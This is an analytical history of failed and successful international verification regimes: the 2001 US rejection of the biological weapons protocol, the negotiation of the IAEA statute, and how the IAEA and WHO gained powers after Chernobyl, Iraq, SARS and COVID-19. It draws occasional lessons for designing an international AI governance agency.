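By 2001 the group had a draft protocol built around a new organization. States would declare certain laboratories and factories, the organization's staff would visit some of them, and a state that suspected a violation could ask for an investigation. The working draft had grown to 343 pages, with many brackets around disputed words, so the chairman, Tibor Tóth, replaced it with a 218-page compromise. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) reports that when the group met in July, speakers for over fifty of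 the roughly fifty-five countries taking part supported his text as the basis for a final decision.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not accept the text of the biological weapons protocol "even with changes". USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons in full.

Mahley mainly argued that the methods of the chemical weapons treaty, which had succeeded a few years earlier, were unsuited to biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so factories that make them are fairly few and easy to recognize, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizable biological facility could be used for weapons work. Mahley said the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and that they changed all the time. States would therefore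 declare an almost random selection, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. His government had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce reliable information.

Mahley then argued that visits could expose American defences against biological attack, and that companies could lose trade secrets merely by letting outsiders see how they had arranged a production line. He did not expect the Senate to approve the text. He also objected that some delegations wanted members to abolish their controls on exports of biological technology.

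Pearson and colleagues, who had long argued for a protocol, called these reasons illogical and said that several had no basis in the text. They pointed out that the United States had agreed to the 1994 mandate and had promised as recently as 2000, with the other G8 countries, to help finish the negotiations. They expected the protocol to work with export controls, medical defences and the threat of retaliation, so that a government considering such weapons would expect discovery and punishment, though they did not claim it would catch every violator. James Leonard, a former American ambassador, had told Congress two weeks earlier that the protocol was clearly imperfect but would still improve American security, according to the record of Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

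The two sides judged the protocol by different tests. Mahley asked whether inspectors could uncover a hidden programme. He had a strong case on this point, and citing past American promises does not answer it. His critics asked whether inspections would make cheating riskier. Even a low chance of discovery might deter some governments, but neither side could show how many. Some of the American promises were also narrower than the protocol. In 1996, President Clinton had asked for investigations of suspected attacks and suspicious outbreaks of disease, which are easier to justify than routine visits to ordinary laboratories.

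Pearson and colleagues urged the other governments to finish the protocol that year anyway, but they did not. The bulletin article *International Criminal Law and Sanctions to Reinforce the BWC* describes how the United States instead offered voluntary national measures later in 2001, most of them old ideas. Since then, the convention has had only review conferences, voluntary exchanges of information and a small support unit in Geneva.

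Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they created a new working group. The group decides by consensus, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. The United States questioned whether any verification arrangements should be legally binding. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

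That percentage overstates how close the talks are to producing inspections. Agreement on each paragraph depends on agreement on the whole report. The draft would set up mechanisms for scientific advice and international cooperation, but on verification it mainly lists what another working group should discuss. The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Even if they do, a review conference in 2027 still has to adopt the report. Twenty-five years after the American rejection, governments are negotiating over whether and how to resume talks on verification.

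### Separating the causes

A broad mandate did the most harm in the trade case. Governments negotiated the broad ITO charter and the narrower GATT at almost the same time, and only the GATT survived. But the GATT also avoided a vote in Congress, and a short treaty that needed one might have failed too, so it is unclear how much the narrower mandate helped. In the atomic case, a narrower text did not help, since Gromyko's proposed ban was far simpler than Baruch's Authority but just as unacceptable to the other side.

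Losing support in the sponsor's own country was decisive for the ITO, but its role in other failures is less clear. The biological protocol ended after George W. Bush succeeded Clinton in January 2001, but the change of president may not explain its failure, because the United States may never have been much of a sponsor. Mahley said that his government had voiced the same doubts since 1995, and Pearson and colleagues counted only about 16 American working papers among more than 450, compared with 44 from Britain. If so, the new administration only said openly what officials had believed for years.

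The Soviet Union and the United States objected to verification for different reasons. The Soviet government feared in 1946 that inspectors would find too much, while the United States feared in 2001 that inspectors would learn its secrets and still miss the weapons. More intrusive inspections might have eased the American concern about missed weapons, had Mahley not ruled that out, but they would have strengthened the Soviet objection.

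Timing is the hardest cause to test, because anyone can blame bad timing after a proposal fails. The ITO offers the best evidence that timing mattered. The International Monetary Fund had the same sponsor and got through Congress in 1945, while memories of the war and the Depression were fresh. The ITO's charter reached Congress four years later, when the Cold War had made free trade a lower priority. An earlier start would probably have helped the atomic plan less, because Stalin's bomb programme was already under way when the UN commission first met.

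The order of steps could be as difficult to settle for an AI agency as it was in 1946. A country that leads in AI would want to see what its rivals have before it accepts limits, and a country that is behind would want the leader to stop first. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Altman's proposal for a US-led forum is open to that objection. Zaidi and Dafoe add several reasons why AI may be harder to control than atomic energy was. Besides being in private hands, AI is already used throughout the economy. Its military value also has no obvious ceiling, whereas a state with enough missiles to strike back after an attack gains little from more. They also see some advantages today, because the great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did and their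 interests are less completely opposed.

Whether AI inspections could work depends on what the inspectors would look for. Many current proposals focus on advanced chips, which Hatz compares to the control of nuclear material. Large clusters of these chips resemble Mahley's chemical factories because there are fairly few of them and an undeclared one would be suspicious. Ordinary rented computers running a copied model are more like his biological laboratories. An agency that had to find both would face the objection that ended the protocol in 2001, so its founders would have a practical reason to limit inspections to the largest sites.

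## Negotiating the IAEA Statute

The IAEA began as a much more modest proposal than the Baruch Plan. On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the main nuclear powers each give some of their uranium and fissionable material, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb, to a new international agency. The agency would store the material and allocate it to peaceful projects, especially power stations in regions short of electricity. His programme became known as Atoms for Peace.

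Eisenhower hoped that the deposits would slowly reduce the stocks available for weapons. He also argued that governments could begin with small amounts and without the worldwide inspections that had caused so much suspicion in earlier talks. According to the State Department's confidential *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), which officials drafted as background for the founding conference, the speech also helped the United States answer a successful Soviet campaign for a ban on nuclear weapons.

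The agency's statute took effect three years and seven months later. *Atoms for Peace*, by Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), describes the statute's successive drafts in detail. Both men had advised the American negotiators. Sources like this are good evidence of who proposed what, but weaker evidence of why the Soviet Union changed its mind.

### Moscow's demand for a ban first

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles took the plan to the Soviet ambassador in January 1954. The Soviet government agreed to talk if every second meeting dealt with its own proposal for an unconditional promise not to use nuclear weapons. In March, Dulles handed over an outline of the agency. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, replied on 27 April. He mostly ignored the outline and insisted that governments agree to the promise before they negotiated about peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

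Molotov also objected on technical grounds that the deposits would be too small to reduce the material going into weapons, and that spreading power reactors would increase the world's supply of weapons material, which they produce as a by-product. He was right about the reactors. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, quotes Gerard Smith, an American official who had to explain to Dulles that Molotov was the better informed of the two. The Americans could only answer that "ways could be found" to prevent misuse.

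Washington rejected the ban because it relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also began to claim less for its own plan. Eisenhower had named smaller stockpiles as one of the agency's four aims, but by May 1954 Dulles was telling Molotov that the proposal was not a measure for controlling weapons. The Americans now argued that cooperation on peaceful uses might make disarmament talks easier later.

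That summer the United States decided to create the agency without the Soviet Union if necessary. Dulles announced this at the UN on 23 September 1954, one day after the Soviet Union had offered in a new note to examine American ideas for preventing the diversion of material to weapons. In November the Soviet government stopped insisting that the ban come first. In July 1955 it agreed to join the negotiations and offered the agency 50 kilograms of fissionable material.

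The order of events suggests that going ahead without Moscow worked, because it could no longer stop the agency by refusing to take part. Wadsworth (1956), in *Report of the Chairman United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting*, gave Dulles a similar account after leading the American side in the next round of talks. He thought the Soviets had accepted that an agency would exist and did not want to oppose something in which most other countries had real hopes, but he also pointed out that they would give up almost nothing by joining. Stalin's death in March 1953 may also have mattered, since Fischer considers such an agreement inconceivable during Stalin's last years. It is not possible to tell from the American documents which of these explanations is right.

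### Eight suppliers write the first draft

The United States first approached Britain and Canada, its closest partners in atomic matters. The three agreed to bring in France and the two main uranium producers, Belgium and South Africa, and later added Australia and Portugal. The group now included every country outside the Soviet bloc that produced uranium in quantity, but no country from Latin America or the Asian mainland. American officials saw that these gaps would cause trouble at the UN and considered inviting Brazil and India. They decided against it, partly because eight governments were already a lot for a drafting group.

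In practice, the American, British and Canadian governments did most of the work. Their informal committee started from a British text and sent its draft to the other five governments in March 1955.

The committee had to decide whether the agency would act as a bank, holding nuclear material itself, or as a "clearing house" that arranged transfers between countries. A bank could reduce weapons stocks on both sides only if the Soviet Union also contributed material, so the United States and Britain leaned towards a clearing house while the Soviets stayed out. The committee's draft allowed for both, and the Americans returned to the idea of a bank once the Soviets had joined.

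Morehead Patterson, the American negotiator at this stage, chose to write a statute that would set out general principles and powers and leave the agency to work out the details after it opened. He wanted to avoid losing time over matters such as where to put the headquarters.

The final statute leaves much undecided. It does not set a price for nuclear material or specify whether the agency buys or leases it. It forbids members to use the agency's help for "any military purpose" but does not define the phrase. France later proposed a definition that covered only nuclear explosions and radioactive poisons, which would have permitted submarine reactors. India proposed a different definition. Both governments withdrew their texts, leaving the agency's future Board of Governors to decide the question case by case.

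On 22 August 1955 the United States sent the draft to all 84 members of the UN and its specialized agencies (separate organizations linked to the UN, such as ICAO). The eight governments planned to revise it after receiving comments and then invite others to join. At the General Assembly that autumn, Asian, African and Middle Eastern delegates objected that they had too little say in the drafting and too few seats on the Board. In response, the eight promised a conference open to every government that had received the draft. The United States also invited Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union into the drafting group, partly to stop the Soviets from calling their own meeting first.

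### The experts' meeting in Geneva

In the week the draft went out, experts from six countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to discuss how an agency might detect diversion. American officials had serious doubts. According to Fischer, they discussed adding radioactive tracers to nuclear material to make it easier to follow, and some estimates of the number of inspectors needed for a single plant were extremely high. John Hall of the US Atomic Energy Commission asked whether the United States should give up Atoms for Peace. He concluded that it should not, because nuclear technology would spread anyway and other suppliers might care less about where it went.

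The physicist Isidor Rabi, who led the American experts, reported that the Soviets had not denied that inspection could work but had shown no enthusiasm for it. Five weeks later, on 1 October, the Soviet Union accepted the eight-state draft as a basis for negotiation and asked for an agency with its own inspectors. In July it had wanted an agency that gave advice and left each recipient responsible for its own material.

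The State Department history suggests the Geneva talks may have caused this change. But the talks can explain only the new Soviet attitude to custody and inspection, because Moscow had dropped its demand for a prior ban and agreed to join before the experts met.

### Who sits on the Board

The enlarged group of twelve met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. Its hardest problem was the Board of Governors, which would run the agency between the yearly meetings of all members. The suppliers did not want to hand over nuclear material to a body they could not control, but the far more numerous countries hoping to receive it also wanted seats.

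The original eight had considered giving more votes to members that contributed more, as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank do. This is fairly simple when everyone contributes money, but the IAEA's founders would have had to compare different kinds of nuclear material, and experts advised them that the technical difficulties were too great. An AI agency could have the same problem if its members contributed chips, models and skilled staff.

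Permanent seats, the other obvious solution, posed problems because more countries were likely to develop important nuclear programmes, a permanent member might contribute little, and all eight governments drafting the statute wanted a permanent seat. In their draft of August 1955, they settled on a Board of sixteen: five leading contributors, five uranium producers and six elected members.

The group of twelve could not agree on a new formula and adjourned for four weeks of private talks. India then proposed a formula that combined technical advancement with geography. The United States and the eight governments that sided with it accepted this after adding two seats, which they expected to go to one Western European and one Latin American country. India objected that the additions upset the regional balance, and abstained on the whole formula. The State Department's *Draft Statute of the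 International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956) contains the text, and Wadsworth's report lists the countries he expected to fill the seats.

| Seats | How the agency fills them | Expected holders in 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Members most advanced in nuclear technology | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada |
| 5 | Most advanced member in each region that has none of the top five | Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia, Japan |
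| 2 | Other uranium producers, from a list of four | Belgium or Portugal, and Czechoslovakia or Poland |
| 1 | A supplier of technical assistance | Probably a Scandinavian country |
| 10 | Election by all members, with attention to regions | Open |

The outgoing Board chooses the first thirteen. The top five have effectively permanent seats, since they keep them for as long as they lead in the technology. The eight-state draft had made actual contributions a condition for these seats, but the twelve dropped this condition, so the five do not have to contribute. Denmark and Iran later proposed an amendment to have the Board take contributions into account. South Africa replied that contributions were hard to value, the same argument that had ended weighted voting, and the two countries withdrew their amendment.

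Wadsworth had wanted a smaller Board made up mainly of contributors. He recommended the compromise to Dulles anyway, because he counted at least 13 of the 23 members as reliable supporters of American positions.

The General Conference, in which every member has one vote, gained power relative to the Board as more states joined the talks. The eight-state draft gave the Board "complete authority" over the agency's policies and left the Conference with elections and control of the budget. The twelve-state draft removed the reference to policy and let the Conference propose subjects to the Board and ask it for reports. The founding conference then gave the General Conference the right to discuss anything within the statute, decide matters that the Board refers to it, and approve the Board's choice of director general.

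The Board still kept control of most decisions. The Conference can only approve a budget or return it to the Board with recommendations. The Board alone appoints inspectors, approves inspection agreements and judges whether a state has broken one.

### Strong inspections for those who ask for help

Patterson preferred a broad statute, and the Americans were willing to leave many decisions to a future Board, but they eventually wanted the rules on safeguards in the treaty itself. The first draft covered safeguards only in general terms. Before the Washington meeting, officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wrote a detailed system, which they considered the minimum required for the United States to supply the agency with material. Most of it went into the twelve-state draft.

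The agency may approve the design of a reactor, require records and reports, and control the chemical processing of used fuel. Its inspectors may go to any place and see any data or person at any time, as needed to account for the material. Bechhoefer and Stein call these powers unprecedented but report relatively little controversy over them at the founding conference.

The likely reason is that no government accepted inspection merely by joining. A state comes under safeguards when it signs an agreement for the agency's help, or when it asks the agency to apply them. According to Wadsworth, membership alone did not require even the main suppliers to provide material, take part in a bank, put their deals with other countries under the agency or admit an inspector. The only specific duty was to pay a small share of the administrative budget.

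The Statute's penalties are weaker than its inspection powers. The Board can stop the agency's help, ask for its material back and report a violation to the UN. The General Conference can suspend, by a two-thirds vote, a member that persistently breaks the rules. But the agency needs the violator's cooperation to get material back, and any further action by the Security Council is subject to the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

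This arrangement placed the burden on countries that lacked nuclear technology. Georgy Zarubin, the Soviet delegate, complained that safeguards would apply mainly to poorer countries and not to those supplying them. India made the most detailed objections:

- It wanted safeguards to rest on each separate agreement rather than on the statute, so that a state could negotiate weaker ones.
- It did not want to account to the agency for ordinary uranium and thorium, only for fissionable material that the agency supplied.
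- It objected to the agency's right to decide what happened to the plutonium that reactors produce.

The dispute over plutonium was the most serious. The Americans feared that countries would stockpile material that they had no peaceful use for yet and that could go into bombs. India replied that the Board could use its power over such material to control other countries' economic development for ever. The Indian delegate also suggested that states with weapons programmes should get no help at all, since fuel from the agency would free their own material for bombs.

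Safeguards took up about half the debates at the founding conference. Under the compromise, ordinary uranium and thorium remained subject to accounting. A state could keep as much plutonium as it could use for research or in reactors it had or was building. It would deposit the rest with the agency and could get it back for the same uses. This was a limited gain for India, because almost nobody had a peaceful use for plutonium in 1956. But the rule protected countries that expected to need plutonium later, and it removed the last obstacle to a unanimous vote.

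The exchange of help for inspection had another weakness, which Bechhoefer and Stein saw at the time. Countries could get reactors and fuel without going through the agency. The United States had already negotiated 41 agreements with 39 countries. The newer ones contained safeguards similar to the agency's, and the parties promised to discuss transferring those safeguards to the agency. The Soviet Union asked its customers for little more than a promise of peaceful use. If direct deals were cheaper or simpler, few governments would ask the agency for anything.

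Altman's proposed forum, which would share AI technology with those who follow its rules, relies on a similar exchange. It could influence countries that need foreign models or chips, but it would have much less influence over the United States and China, which build their own.

### The conference of 1956

Delegates from 82 states met at UN headquarters in New York for just over a month, until 26 October 1956. States outside the drafting group proposed the vast majority of the amendments. Bechhoefer and Stein report that about half of the amendments put to a vote passed. They do not say how many of those came from states outside the drafting group, but their notes give the outcomes of many individual proposals.

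| Proposal | Sponsors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Let the General Conference decide matters the Board refers to it | Indonesia, Pakistan | Adopted, 63 to 1 |
| Let any state put its own nuclear activities under safeguards | Thailand | Adopted |
| Let national officials accompany inspectors if the state wishes | Switzerland | Adopted, 77 to 0 |
| Help members find outside finance for projects | Twenty Latin American states | Adopted, 57 to 0 |
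| Let the General Conference determine general policy | Poland | Rejected, 37 to 24 |
| Give Africa and the Middle East more places on the Board | Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Syria | Failed on a tie, 26 to 26 |
| Create a world university of the atom | Bolivia, Ecuador | Rejected |

Governments outside the drafting group could add services, procedural protections and rights of discussion, but they could not change who ran the agency. All twelve drafting governments defended the formula for choosing the Board, including the Soviet Union and India, which had both disliked parts of it in Washington. The American delegate argued that changing even a small part would upset the whole compromise.

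The critics got two concessions. The conference agreed to put a review of the statute on the agenda of the fifth annual General Conference, and it gave all six elected seats on the Preparatory Commission to countries from Asia, Africa and Latin America. All the delegations then supported the statute, and seventy states signed it on 26 October.

Bechhoefer and Stein recommend the same procedure for other treaties, with a small but representative group writing the text and the full conference changing it only if two-thirds of the members demand it. Both men had worked for the side that benefited most from this method. The method produced an agreement among Cold War opponents in five weeks, but only after almost three years of preparation. The first group of eight was also not representative enough to avoid a revolt at the General Assembly.

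The Americans had waited to say how much material they would give. In April, Wadsworth had advised against naming an amount while India was still contesting the safeguards, to keep some bargaining power. On the last day of the conference, with the safeguards settled, the United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the form that fuels reactors and some bombs. It also promised to match the combined contributions of all other countries before July 1960. The Soviet Union had offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20. With such unequal pledges, the bank could not have drawn down both superpowers' stocks as Eisenhower had imagined.

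### The Preparatory Commission and ratification

The Preparatory Commission started on the day the Statute was signed. Its members were the twelve governments that had drafted the Statute and six elected ones (Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, Japan, Pakistan and Peru). Its job was to plan the agency's first year, prepare the first General Conference, negotiate a draft agreement with the UN and choose the thirteen unelected members of the first Board. Unlike PICAO, the provisional aviation body, it did none of the agency's actual work.

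The *Report of the Preparatory Commission of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) proposed 369 posts and an administrative budget of $4.1 million for the period to the end of 1958. That budget included the Commission's own costs, which it had met by borrowing from the UN. The largest unit, with 95 posts, would provide translation, printing and other conference services. The safeguards division and the inspection unit would have 18 posts between them.

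The Commission expected safeguards work in the first year to be mostly checking the designs of proposed projects. It gave priority to training scientists and to the use of radioactive materials in medicine, farming and industry, because many members lacked the trained people to do anything larger. It postponed deciding whether the agency should have its own laboratory. The programme required very little of the eighteen governments, and all of them approved it.

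In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the president to join such an agency with the approval of Congress or the Senate's consent to a treaty. Eisenhower chose to seek the Senate's consent, and said he would also ask Congress for authority to transfer the nuclear material. Many members of Congress disliked supplying it through an international body. Fischer explains that they preferred direct agreements, which let Congress choose the recipients and keep American material away from the Soviet Union and its allies.

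The Senate gave its consent on 18 June 1957, on the condition that every future amendment to the statute come back to it for approval. Under the statute, an amendment takes effect for every member once two-thirds of them have accepted it, and a member that objects may leave. If the Senate refused an amendment that the other members had adopted, the United States would withdraw. Anyone who wanted to enlarge the agency's powers by amendment now risked losing its largest supplier.

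The eight-state draft would have let the agency start after eight ratifications, including three from among the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. The final statute kept the rule about the five powers but raised the total to eighteen. Enough states had ratified by 29 July 1957, nine months after the signing, whereas ICAO's Convention took 27 months. Governments had less reason to hesitate over the IAEA because they could join without accepting inspection or promising any material. The first General Conference opened in Vienna that October, almost three years and ten months after Eisenhower's speech.

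## How the IAEA and the WHO gained powers after crises

The IAEA had very little to do when it opened. Fischer's 1987 article *Looking back* lists four tasks Eisenhower had in mind for the agency and concludes that by 1957 none was likely to be possible soon. The superpowers were not going to hand over enough fissile material to slow the arms race. Eisenhower had expected nuclear fuel to be scarce, but there was a glut, and nuclear power that could compete on price was much further off than he had thought. A UN conference in 1955 had already made public most of the nuclear secrets the agency was meant to share. The agency was also supposed to apply safeguards, but it had no system for them and nothing to safeguard, because suppliers exported under their own inspection rules or under none.

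Forty years later, the agency's Board approved rules that let inspectors visit factories containing no nuclear material. In his longer history of the agency, Fischer's general explanation for this kind of growth is that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance when nuclear energy was going well and accepted a larger role for it when things went badly. The history of the IAEA and of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, only partly supports the idea that the founders of an AI agency could rely on this pattern, starting small and expecting a crisis to bring more powers.

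### Safeguards before the first accident

The United States, the agency's sponsor, caused the first setback. In 1958 it agreed to supply reactors and fuel to Euratom, the nuclear organization of six Western European countries, and let Euratom carry out its own inspections. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's American director general, protested to Eisenhower without success, because the United States cared more about binding West Germany into Western Europe. The agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. It also removed the Soviet Union's main reason to support safeguards, which was to have West Germany monitored. The Soviet Union then backed an Indian proposal to postpone creating a safeguards division, which the Board rejected by 17 votes to 6.

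Japan and Canada broke the deadlock by volunteering. Canada had in effect donated uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and in January 1959 the Board approved special safeguards for the reactor. General rules took another two years and covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat. Inspectors normally had to give a week's notice, and the host government could refuse any individual inspector. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, when it checked the design of a small research reactor in Norway.

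In June 1963 the Soviet Union reversed its position on safeguards. Its governor, Vassily Emelyanov, surprised the Board by saying that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task, and he voted to extend them to reactors of any size. Fischer considers several reasons for the reversal, including better relations with Washington after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and Soviet regret at having helped China towards a bomb. He thinks the underlying cause was concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme.

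With both superpowers in favour, the Board adopted a new safeguards system in 1965 and extended it in 1966 to plants that reprocess used fuel and in 1968 to plants that make new fuel. The United States began to require IAEA safeguards in new and amended supply agreements with countries outside Euratom. Every customer except Japan objected at first, but they all needed American fuel. By mid-1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 states covering 78 reactors, up from 11 states and 36 reactors six years earlier.

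These safeguards still applied only to particular reactors or shipments. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in March 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The five recognized nuclear powers did not have to accept any safeguards. The duty to accept safeguards came from the new treaty, so nobody had to amend the IAEA's Statute. An amendment would have required the consent of the US Senate.

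A committee open to all IAEA members took eight months to write the standard agreement for NPT safeguards. Industrial countries used the committee to limit what inspectors could do. On routine visits, inspectors would check only material the state had declared, and only at "strategic points" agreed in advance for each plant. The committee kept the agency's right to make "special inspections" elsewhere, but the agency did not use it at an undeclared site for more than twenty years.

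None of this growth in the IAEA's powers was caused by an accident. The superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and inspecting those countries served that interest but required little of the superpowers themselves. The Cuban missile crisis was a shock, but it did not expose a fault in safeguards, and at most it made the superpowers more willing to cooperate.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

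Governments rejected a pair of treaties after one reactor accident, then adopted a very similar pair after another accident seven years later.

In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The containment structure held, and nobody was physically injured. Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director general, recommended two binding conventions, one on prompt notification of accidents and one on mutual assistance. The Board turned both down because it thought clear guidelines would be enough. The agency published the guidelines in 1984 and 1985, according to its bulletin.

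On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded, and the outside world did not find out for two days. The IAEA's Board met on 21 May and called for a meeting of government experts. Experts from 62 countries started from working drafts and existing guidelines, and agreed on two draft conventions in about five weeks.

The IAEA's General Conference approved the notification and assistance conventions in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The notification convention took effect on 27 October 1986 and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The assistance convention followed in February 1987. They took effect quickly partly because each needed the consent of only three states.

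The notification convention requires a government to warn others about an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. The experts could not settle every question about which accidents to include, and some recorded reservations, according to their report to the IAEA Board. The five nuclear powers partly resolved this by voluntarily promising to apply the convention to all their nuclear activities, in statements listed in Szasz's late 1986 note, *International Atomic Energy Agency*.

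Under the conventions, the IAEA passes on warnings and helps arrange assistance, but it did not gain the right to enter a power station and judge whether it was safe. The Board had decided in 1974 that the agency's safety standards for reactors would be recommendations, and it rejected binding rules again in the 1980s. Governments negotiated a Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994. Its drafters left out the agency's detailed codes because they feared freezing standards that would need to change. The preamble, reprinted in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), describes the treaty as an "incentive Convention" that commits states to fundamental principles.

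The IAEA's practical role grew more than its legal one. Since 1982 it had offered to send expert teams to review how a nuclear power station was run. Requests rose after Chernobyl, increasingly from industrialized countries. The number of missions went from six in 1986 to eleven in 1989, then settled at five to seven a year. By the end of 1995, all but three members with working power reactors had received a mission. The teams could only advise, though Fischer considers them influential.

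Chernobyl differed from Three Mile Island mainly because it contaminated other countries. Governments could treat Three Mile Island as an American problem, but after Chernobyl every neighbour of a nuclear state had a reason to want early warning. The Soviet government, which had the most to hide, was also unusually open in the summer of 1986, and its experts discussed most of the reactor's design faults at a meeting in Vienna that August. The failed attempt of 1979 also helped, because it had produced the guidelines that experts worked from in 1986.

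### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Israel's bombing of Iraq's largest research reactor in 1981 drew attention to inspections in the country, but in the years before the Gulf War the IAEA was still inspecting only twice a year. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council gave the IAEA far wider rights there, alongside a special commission for other weapons. Inspectors found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by three methods and to design a bomb. French and other estimates suggested that such a programme would have cost an industrialized country more than ten billion dollars.

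Much of Iraq's secret nuclear work had gone on at Tuwaitha, the research centre that inspectors already visited. The site had more than eighty buildings besides the declared ones, and the 1971 rules gave inspectors no routine access to them. The IAEA's accounting had worked as designed, since Iraq had not diverted significant amounts of the material it had declared, but the agency had no reliable way to find material or plants that a state kept secret.

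Hans Blix, the director general, told the Board in July 1991 that he needed intelligence from governments about where to look, a clear right to go there at short notice, and the backing of the Security Council. The Board soon confirmed that the agreements of the 1970s already allowed special inspections at undeclared sites. In January 1992 the Council's president declared that its members would take "appropriate measures" if the agency reported a violation.

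North Korea then tested these arrangements. In 1992 the agency's analysis showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted, and American satellite images revealed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. Blix used the legal right he had asked for and demanded a special inspection, but North Korea refused. The Board reported the breach to the Security Council, which only invited North Korea to comply. The United States negotiated a deal in 1994 that froze the programme but put off inspectors' access to the two sites for at least five years.

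The agency's staff therefore looked for ways to make wider access part of normal inspections, and in 1993 they began work on a package of reforms. In June 1995 the Board approved the measures that needed no new legal authority. A committee held 55 meetings to write the rest into an Additional Protocol, which each state can add to its safeguards agreement. Some European Union governments objected that the protocol would expose commercial secrets, raise constitutional problems and burden only the countries without nuclear weapons. The Board approved it on 15 May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq.

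States that accept the Additional Protocol have to report much more about their nuclear activities. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site and can visit plants that make parts for enrichment machines. But joining is voluntary, even for states already in the NPT. Australia's protocol was in force by December 1997, while Algeria's, which the Board approved in 2004, was still not in force at the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 137 states with both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force at that date, and 47 with only the older safeguards agreement.

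Governments have defended this freedom. In a 2023 resolution, the agency's General Conference called the protocol "the sovereign decision of any State", and Russia opposes making it mandatory, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace. States can also stop cooperating. Iran told the agency in February 2021 that it would stop applying the protocol, according to a timeline by the broadcaster KVIA.

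The crisis clearly caused this change, since no proposal for such access succeeded in the 1980s. The change took far longer than the response to Chernobyl because governments had to allow entry to their own territory, which is harder to agree to than sharing information.

### SARS and the International Health Regulations

The WHO's constitution lets its members adopt regulations on the spread of disease. These bind every member that does not reject them within a set period, much as ICAO's annexes do, so the WHO can gain powers without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty. The WHO had used this method for decades, but by the 1990s the International Health Regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Members asked for a revision in 1995, but the work went slowly.

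SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. The Chinese government did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003. The International Health Regulations had not required a report, because SARS was not on their list of notifiable diseases. The WHO issued global alerts and advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong, although the rules at the time gave it no clear authority to do so. SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed fewer than 800 before health authorities contained it in July.

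The revised Regulations, which members adopted in May 2005, took effect in June 2007. Governments must now report any event that might become an international emergency, whatever the disease, within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO can act on information from journalists or doctors and ask a government to confirm it. Its director-general can declare an emergency even if the affected country disagrees.

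This was a large increase in authority after an outbreak that killed fewer than 800 people. Members had already spent eight years discussing the revision, and SARS showed what was wrong with the old list. The revision also left out the powers that governments most dislike. The WHO's advice on travel and trade remained non-binding, its experts needed permission to enter a country, and it could not penalize a government for reporting late.

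### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 was a far greater shock. The WHO estimates that nearly 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years. The pandemic exposed weaknesses in the 2005 Regulations. An international team studying the origins of the virus did not begin work in Wuhan until January 2021, after long negotiations with China. Rich countries had by then bought most of the early vaccine supply.

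Governments responded with two sets of negotiations, one of which amended the Regulations. Members adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, and these took effect for most countries in September 2025. The amendments added a higher level of alert, a "pandemic emergency", and created a committee to help members apply the rules. They did not let the WHO punish anyone or send investigators without consent. In 2022 the United States had proposed stronger rules that would have given a government 48 hours to accept an offer of help from the WHO before the organization shared what it knew with others.

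The other negotiation, over a new treaty, began with a decision by the members in December 2021. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, as the WHO records. It contains commitments on prevention, research and the supply of medicines. It also states that the WHO's staff have no authority to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans.

The Pandemic Agreement is still not in force. It needs sixty ratifications, and governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. They missed their first deadline of May 2026. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they now aim to finish the annex by May 2027.

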